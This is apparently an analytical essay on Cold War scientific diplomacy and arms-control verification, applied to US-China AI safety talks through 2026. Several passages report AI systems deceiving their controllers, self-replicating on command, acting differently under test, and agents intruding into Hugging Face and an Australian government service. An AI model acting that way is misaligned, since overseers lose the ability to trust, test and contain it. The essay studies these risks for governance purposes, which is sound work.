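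Soviet leaders may have given up missile defences because they expected them to fail. In August 1970 CIA analysts thought Moscow had scaled back its system after recognising that an attacker could overwhelm or exhaust it. Leonid Brezhnev also wanted some kind of arms agreement. There is little evidence that scientists made their case to him directly, although Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant documents are still classified.

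The White House did not favour a ban on missile defence at first either. In a declassified memo of May 1969, included in Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Henry Kissinger told Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited missile defence, partly as a bargaining chip. Congress was so reluctant to pay for it that the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviet delegation was interested, which made a larger system even harder to justify in the United States.

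The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives more credit to experts inside the United States. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that they developed the theory of arms control, that Washington adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. In his account, Pugwash would be one of the channels.

The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable reason to do something they were already inclined to do. Von Hippel credits them with more influence than that, but even this much could have decided the matter in a divided government. The Soviet scientists were the ones who changed their minds, so this case gives little support to critics who have accused scientists campaigning for arms control of unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy.

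### Three seismic stations

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed "black boxes" of instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. Governments did not take up the idea, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. In 1986 a private group did something similar.

In 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration would not join him, arguing in part that nobody could verify a complete ban. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, on 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three American seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American and Soviet scientists were running the stations together by the end of the summer. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*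 reported that the Academy's vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, said the aim was to show that countries could verify a complete test ban.

Stations close to a test site can detect smaller explosions than distant stations can, and they help scientists estimate an explosion's size. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were. Americans who distrusted Velikhov could still examine the recordings.

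Soviet openness had limits. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, said the Soviet government had not decided whether to let the team record Soviet nuclear tests once they resumed, perhaps because it didn't want foreigners to measure them precisely. Soviet tests resumed in 1987, and American tests continued until 1992.

The project therefore didn't stop testing, but it weakened an argument against stopping and brought foreign scientists to a place that had been closed to them. Velikhov was also Gorbachev's chief technical adviser on nuclear arms control. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), von Hippel credits Velikhov with helping to open several other Soviet weapons programmes to outsiders between 1986 and 1989. Gorbachev already wanted to reassure the West, and the scientists gave him a way to do so without giving up much.

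Scientists could also explain their own country's politics. In April 1985 the Soviets were refusing to cut their missiles while Reagan's missile shield went ahead. Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, told his hosts in Moscow that if they made cuts, Americans would lose interest in paying for the shield. Gorbachev later stopped making a missile deal depend on the shield, which was in line with this advice, though he had other reasons for it.

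### Biologists behind a civilian front

Bohr's letter also warned that medical science had created means of killing on a terrifying scale. In 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that a nuclear power did not need one. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention, which Millionshchikov counted among Pugwash's achievements, did not provide for inspections.

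The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who soon became a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It made vaccines and drugs, but its institutes also worked on weapons based on plague, anthrax and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

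In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk, mapped where the victims had been, and showed that most of them had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. His trust in fellow scientists had helped spread a false story, which he corrected with ordinary scientific methods once he could collect his own evidence.

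Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. One of them, Ken Alibek, had been deputy head of Biopreparat. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found that they weren't. So some of the people who broke the convention may have thought they were matching an American programme.

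### When scientific trust helps

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that seem to matter.

| | Bohr's open world | Missile defences | Seismic stations | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both sides agree on the danger** | Bohr convinced few leaders | Increasingly, by 1972 | Partly; Washington did not want a test ban | On paper only |
| **Scientists have access to leaders** | Briefly | Yes, especially in Moscow | Yes, in Moscow | Yes, and they used it to promote the weapons |
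| **Scientists can speak freely** | No, because of wartime secrecy | Within limits | Increasingly | No |
| **The other side can check the results** | Yes, if states had accepted inspection | Yes, by calculation | Yes, from shared recordings | No |
| **The knowledge gives no military advantage** | No | Largely true | Largely true | No |

Scientists' access to leaders does not by itself promote peace, although it is the condition that advocates of scientific diplomacy usually stress. Ovchinnikov had much the same kind of access as Velikhov and used it to start an arms programme. Influential scientists can make a government more cautious or more ambitious, depending on what they believe and what they want for their institutes.

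Freedom to speak matters most when scientists give testimony. Soviet delegates to Pugwash worked under official supervision, but this did not undermine the argument about missile defences, because the Americans didn't need to believe anything the delegates said about secret Soviet facilities. For Sverdlovsk, the Americans needed honest testimony, and the people who could have given it would have been punished for doing so.

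Biology also fails the last condition. Research into how a disease spreads can improve a vaccine or a weapon, and no one can tell from the laboratory or the published paper which it is for. By contrast, a state can learn a good deal about a rival's bombs from a seismograph, but very little about how to build one.

### Scientists and AI safety

Senior scientists from China and the West have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, AI's version of Pugwash. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, it warned that some systems already showed signs of deceiving the people meant to control them.

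People from both countries really did agree, but most of them were already worried before they arrived. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, gives a wider view. According to the report, published in February 2026, experts still disagree sharply about how likely AI is to escape human control. China and other countries backed the report, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to.

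Scientists' access to political leaders is uneven too. Yao is prominent enough to have received a public letter from Xi Jinping, and Xue Lan, another participant, advises the Chinese government on AI policy. Evangelista leaves open several questions about China, including whether Xi would follow such people against the wishes of his security services. He also notes that Chinese and American scientists have far more contact than their Cold War predecessors did, so a meeting between them is less special. In the United States, many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to sell it, and they sign agreements to keep its details secret.

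Scientists can check each other's results more easily in AI, because some developers publish their models' weights. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two such models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves on a computer when told to do so. This came close to one of the Beijing red lines. The test was easier than a real escape, because nobody was trying to stop the models. But an American who doubted the result could download the same models and repeat the test. Outsiders cannot download the leading American companies' most advanced systems to run such checks.

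Another problem is that, according to the International AI Safety Report, AI models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Two honest laboratories could therefore both conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Seismologists never had this problem, because measuring an underground explosion does not change its size.

### What rivals can safely share

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them is Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that transferring more complex safety technologies requires more trust, because engineers have to work closely together and each side risks exposing sensitive information. Another, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race in which investment in safety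 can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

Evidence that a danger exists is the easiest thing to share. If American researchers showed that a common training method produced models that lied to their developers, Chinese laboratories would learn about a problem they probably had too, but gain little they could use against the United States. The same is true of agreed definitions, such as what counts as losing control of a system, and of accident reports that leave out how the system worked.

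Tests for dangerous abilities need more care, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain part of the recipe, and a test of hacking may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed. Laboratories could share the scores and general method while keeping the questions secret, but then the other side would have to take more on trust.

Methods for controlling AI are the hardest case, because a model that reliably does what its makers want is also a better weapon. Suppose either the United States or China is sure to build a superintelligence, and the United States has a method that cuts the chance of losing control of it from 30% to 20%. The United States puts China's chance of building one first at 10%, and thinks sharing the method with China would raise this to 12% by making Chinese AI more useful.

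| | Keep the method secret | Share it |
|---|---|---|
| China builds first and keeps control | 7% | 9.6% |
| Whoever builds first loses control | 21% | 20% |

Sharing lowers the chance of losing control by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of Chinese domination by 2.6 points, so it makes sense for the United States only if losing control would be more than 2.6 times as bad as being dominated. If the method made Chinese AI safer without speeding it up, sharing would make sense as long as losing control was worse than being dominated. A government should therefore ask how much a safety method would speed up its rival, and the engineers who know the answer may disagree.

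Current restrictions make few such distinctions. Between 2010 and 2021, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's armed forces. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The Chinese government has advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States because it fears they might reveal secrets or be detained.

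Each government has some reason for this, because AI researchers can easily move between civilian and military work. But the rules discourage the safest kind of cooperation. Two teams, one in Beijing and one in California, could run the same experiment on the same published model and compare results without sharing chips, secret code or unpublished weights. Both countries would give up very little by exempting such work.

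## Whether verification or deterrence can replace trust

Governments that distrust each other too much to let their scientists work together may still be able to limit an arms race by checking what the other side does, or by threatening it with harm if it goes too far. Both approaches have advocates who think trust is unnecessary. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that if monitoring reveals cheating at once, it no longer matters whether the other state wants only safety or something more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain one another in AI by threatening sabotage, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

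According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible when relations between states were tense as well as when they were good.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Arms control is still rare, although states would save a great deal of money by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states can't make a deal.

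The more tempting it is to cheat, the more reliably inspectors must detect it. In a simplified version of the model, suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 per round and has a 10% chance of succeeding in that round. Success would leave the state 50 better off than keeping the agreement, and getting caught would leave it 10 worse off. Before counting the risk of discovery, the programme's expected value is 5 − 1 = 4. If inspectors detect an unfinished programme with probability d, that risk reduces the programme's expected value by 10 × 0.9 × d, so the state gains nothing by cheating once d reaches 4/9, or about 44%. If faster research raises the chance of success to 15%, inspectors need a detection rate of about 76%.

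If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement in this model, however much a state could gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see the cheating immediately and respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. That offers less protection if the other state has shut down its own project, because it would have to restart the project while the cheater was already working.

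Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

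Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could watch a battleship under construction for years, but limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

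The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory closely, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would detect enough of them.

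However, good monitoring can't keep a state in an agreement it no longer wants. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, even though battleships were still easy to count.

### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They rate 24 weapons technologies on two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might uncover.

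| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s. The technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement. | Warships and combat aircraft. States rely on spies or on restricted inspections. |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material. Inspections must be intrusive, but they reveal little about other forces. | Satellites since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons. Agreements almost always fail. |

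Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Satellites entered it as they became more useful. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would expose too many secrets. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

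In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Once it put its missiles in silos, American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

AI seems to belong in the dead zone, because any difference between a military system and a civilian one is likely to lie deep in the code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they build. They admit that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That would be too late if the first use of a superintelligence were decisive.

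Only five of the 24 technologies fall into the dead zone, so the evidence for it is thinner than the total suggests. But the one exception among those five, the ban on biological weapons, offers little reassurance, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after signing it.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept this forecast for AI in general but think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the largest data centres and recognisable chips, so satellites could find it. The economy and the armed forces would not depend on the project until it succeeded. A state could also run its military AI on other computers, so inspectors at the training site would learn little about its forces.

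A rival could probably find a data centre large enough to train a superintelligence, at least for now, but finding out what goes on inside is harder. The data centre could be training next year's commercial model or answering customers' questions, and its owners could switch between these tasks quickly. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that spies could often locate nuclear plants but could rarely tell what was happening inside them without inspections.

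If states agreed to limit the computing power any training run could use, inspectors could check only a project's size and ignore its purpose. This would make verification easier but would also hold back civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme version, in which the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on armies easier to verify.

Katzke and Futerman's claim that the project would have few links to the rest of the economy is also doubtful. An AI company would probably build superintelligence with many of the methods it uses in its commercial products, so inspectors could learn valuable trade secrets. Large training runs therefore seem most like nuclear plants, which states can control if they accept intrusive inspections.

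Verification may work only for a limited time. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state had described its declared work accurately and that it was doing no undeclared work.

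Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trusted and comparing the results. They could also use power meters to help estimate how much computing the data centre had done in total. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of that total, the state would have to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do these jobs. The last column of the table lists what a state using each method would still have to take on trust.

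| Method | Readiness in mid-2025 | What a state still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips that record their activity | Some versions are common, but not ones that would withstand a determined state | The companies that design and make the chips |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Engineers could add some to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | That nobody has tampered with the devices |
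| Power meters and other sensors | Engineers could add them to existing data centres, but researchers still need ways to detect faked records | The sensors, and the computers that analyse their readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | That somebody who knows of cheating will report it |
| Interviews with staff | Nearly ready to use | That interviewers can spot a lie |
| National intelligence | In use | A state's own spies, whose findings others can't easily check |

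Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them. Until they do, a determined state could probably get around the technical verification methods. Methods that rely on people are available sooner, but work badly if only a few loyal staff know about the cheating. These methods may also favour the more secretive country. During the Cold War, American officials thought their society's openness put them at a disadvantage, because Moscow could learn so much about the United States without inspectors.

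*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that finding hidden data centres looks difficult and recommends tracking the chips instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already outlined a system in which each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry and auditors would check a random sample. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

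Belfield proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, certifies their AI regulation. Countries that need foreign chips would have a strong reason to join the scheme, but China's reason to join would weaken as its own chips improve. After years of American export controls, Beijing might also see the scheme as another attempt to restrict its access to chips.

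A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large training runs but let companies keep running existing models such as those behind ChatGPT. Chips usually have to exchange much more data to train a large model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could limit training by slowing the connections between chips. The treaty would also have its inspection body develop better monitoring technology.

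More proposals followed in 2026, including William MacAskill's plan for a global convention and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Rendall and colleagues cite both but still treat as open whether a limit on superintelligence could be verified and whether states would accept the monitoring it required.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They propose using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent instead. A government has little reason to start a superintelligence project if it expects its rivals to disable it before it is finished. Rivals would have a motive to attack whether they expected the builders to control the AI or to lose control of it.

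Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by having insiders tamper with training data. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then strike data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify the centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

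*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. It is uncertain whether states could do either. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary commercial project, and a state would have to recognise it before it succeeded. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent, but North Korea has nuclear weapons.

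Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI projects are easy targets. At most companies, they write, a spy needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a state could not easily escape those strikes by building its data centre underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. That is a good reason to think missiles would still work, but it does not address the worry that they would be the only threat left.

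Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks partly because training often fails on its own, so a saboteur can go unnoticed. But a government that blames a bug for its failed training run has no reason to abandon the project. If rivals advertise their ability to sabotage but conceal each attack, governments may mistake any real bug for an attack.

Preparing to carry out such a threat could itself set off a security dilemma. To make the threat credible, a state would need access to its rival's data centres and power plants before any crisis. The rival could not tell whether that access was meant to stop a superintelligence or to cripple its own economy in a war.

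Even so, *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that MAIM has one advantage over a race, because mutual deterrence slows everyone, whereas racing states try to speed themselves up and slow their rivals down. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. Their scheme would therefore need much of the verification that they criticise a treaty for lacking.

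### The trust that remains

Inspections can replace trust on the point they check, but how safe it is to admit inspectors depends partly on what the other state would do with the information. Saddam had good reason to fear inspectors because the United States was trying to remove him. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting Soviet power.

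A neutral inspector could ease this fear, but only if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the United States reportedly used them to spy.

Using instruments to verify compliance turns a diplomatic problem into an engineering one. This can help, because American and Chinese engineers could take a power meter apart together to check it, while neither country can inspect the other's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect secret code and report only whether a project complied. Both governments would then have to trust that nobody had trained the inspecting AI to overlook one side's cheating, and that a more capable AI could not fool it.

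Katzke and Futerman think verification's main role could be to create some initial trust, which would grow as states saw each other keep the agreement. This is plausible, but states might learn little about each other from near-perfect monitoring, since even a hostile state would comply if it was sure to be caught cheating. They would learn more from looser inspections, but with a greater risk that cheating would go undetected. In Argentina and Brazil, some trust came first, and formal inspections later helped to preserve it.

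A demand for inspections shows that one state won't rely on another's word, but the United States and China already know this about each other. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the state may be hiding a violation or, like Iraq, protecting something else.

Deterrence by sabotage relies on each side's fear of the other, but it also requires some trust. Each side must expect the other to recognise restraint and leave ordinary data centres alone, because a government that expected its rival to attack whatever it did would gain nothing by holding back.

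## What US-China contacts on AI have achieved

Neither government can recognise the other's restraint unless their officials talk to each other. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese account, carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the two sides had a professional and constructive exchange about AI's risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI. Neither side announced an agreement, and no second round took place before Joe Biden left office.

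### From Geneva to the Washington summit

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted that policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

Trade then dominated official contacts for well over a year. Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and their Beijing summit in May 2026 led to a joint Board of Trade. Lower-level contacts could be harder to arrange. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies had refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. The advisers arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

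AI returned to the agenda on 20 September 2026, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, as part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described their exchange on AI as the first of its kind, so Beijing apparently saw it as a new start rather than a continuation of Geneva. According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's managers for an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said AI labs could slow down whenever they liked.

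Xi then visited Washington for three days, until 25 September. He and Trump agreed to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

### One agreement, two accounts

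The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says the two leaders agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry calls the forum the China-US AI Dialogue and said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Trump uses "superintelligence" for all kinds of AI, so the dialogue need not cover superintelligence in the stricter sense.

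The two governments also describe different agendas. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither topic appears in China's public summary of the agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. In Shenzhen that month, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". If both men meant what they said, the two countries disagree about what the talks should lead to.

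Trump had also limited in advance what the talks could achieve. A few weeks before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down. Just before it, according to Mint, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that he has also made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. These positions leave little room for an agreement on the pace of AI development or on access to the most advanced models. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he didn't offer to slow down either.

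### What happened in November

When He and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November, China complained about recent American economic restrictions. The official Chinese summary, which The Beijing News published, does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which sounds firmer than anything in the Chinese account.

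The next day Bessent gave a more specific version on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. Trump and Xi may have reached a real understanding, or Bessent may have made a friendly conversation sound more definite than it was.

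It is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were working out the agenda and attendees. But no account of the meeting seems to have appeared by 5 December, and neither government seems to have announced any results.

Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up the incident channel. A week later, they had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has used it.

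### Why a warning channel is hard to build

An incident in June 2026 illustrates the case for the channel. During an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if AI agents reached sensitive Chinese or American systems instead. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

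This is a new form of the dilemma of interpretation, because an intrusion by a runaway agent may look the same to the network's operators as one by a military hacker, and they may have only hours to decide how to respond. An early phone call could help, but only if the caller knows what happened. 李 and 赫德林 point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, a commentary in Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao*, that no US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The White House might therefore learn from Beijing that an American agent was in a Chinese power grid.

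Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, similarly called for the two countries to define a serious loss of control and set deadlines for reporting one, with consequences for a side that fails to report. Its post, which appears in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, quotes people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that they left the details for November because time was short.

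A hotline also doesn't help if one side won't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Beijing may have wanted to show anger, or its officials may not have been ready to talk. Either could happen again after an AI incident, particularly if the officials answering the phone needed their leaders' permission to speak.

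### Four tests

The table shows how each step rates as a costly signal and as an act of trust, whether the other side can check it, and whether it changed behaviour.

| Step | Did it cost anything? | Did it expose either side to harm? | Can the other side check it? | Did it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Officials' time | No | There was no promise to check | Not visibly |
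| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Very little | Slightly | No | Not visibly |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Very little | No | There is no promise to check yet | Senior officials now discuss AI |
| Incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | Little until somebody uses it | Only once somebody uses it | Partly | Not yet |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Depends on what "involved" means | Possibly, in a fast-moving war | No | Not visibly |

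China may have given up slightly more than the United States did in the nuclear statement. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has some reason to let a machine retaliate for them. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, though officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about such an attack. But nothing suggests that China was planning an automatic system. American inspectors also could not find one by looking at missiles, because the difference would be in the software.

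The military understanding could require both armies to give up much more if they took it seriously. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, and Hegseth wants speed too. Armies slow down if an officer has to approve every strike, but hardly at all if the officer can approve a whole operation in the morning. Trump and Xi could both sincerely want human control but mean different kinds of approval. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

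The incident channel comes closest to requiring trust. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company gets into an American hospital's computers, and Beijing calls Washington before anyone there has noticed. By calling, Beijing admits that a Chinese company lost control of its software, and Washington could use the admission to justify sanctions. If the Americans quietly fix the problem instead, each government has learned something about the other. Washington could check part of the warning against the hospital's own records, but they would not show whether the break-in was an accident, and a hostile government could use the channel to disguise an attack as a mistake.

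### Restraint outside the AI talks

China's clearest act of restraint that November was to extend a pause on its export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Days earlier, its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions, which it said violated what the two presidents had agreed. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* points out that China could have retaliated simply by letting the pause run out.

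In doing this, China gave up a chance to put pressure on Washington. But it could stop exporting the minerals in January, when the truce expires, and a researcher at the commerce ministry said China still had "many options". Xi also had domestic reasons to avoid a fight before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Washington says China has not kept its promise to make rare earths easier to buy, according to Sky News Arabia.

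American policy towards Chinese AI became stricter while the two sides were talking. The chip rule restricts a source that, by one think tank's estimate, would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had also sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, 2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, where his job is to reduce misunderstandings with He Lifeng. His dual role arguably gives the talks a senior official with real power, but it also makes it harder for Beijing to believe that what it tells him about an incident will not be used to justify sanctions.

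### Whether this is how trust begins

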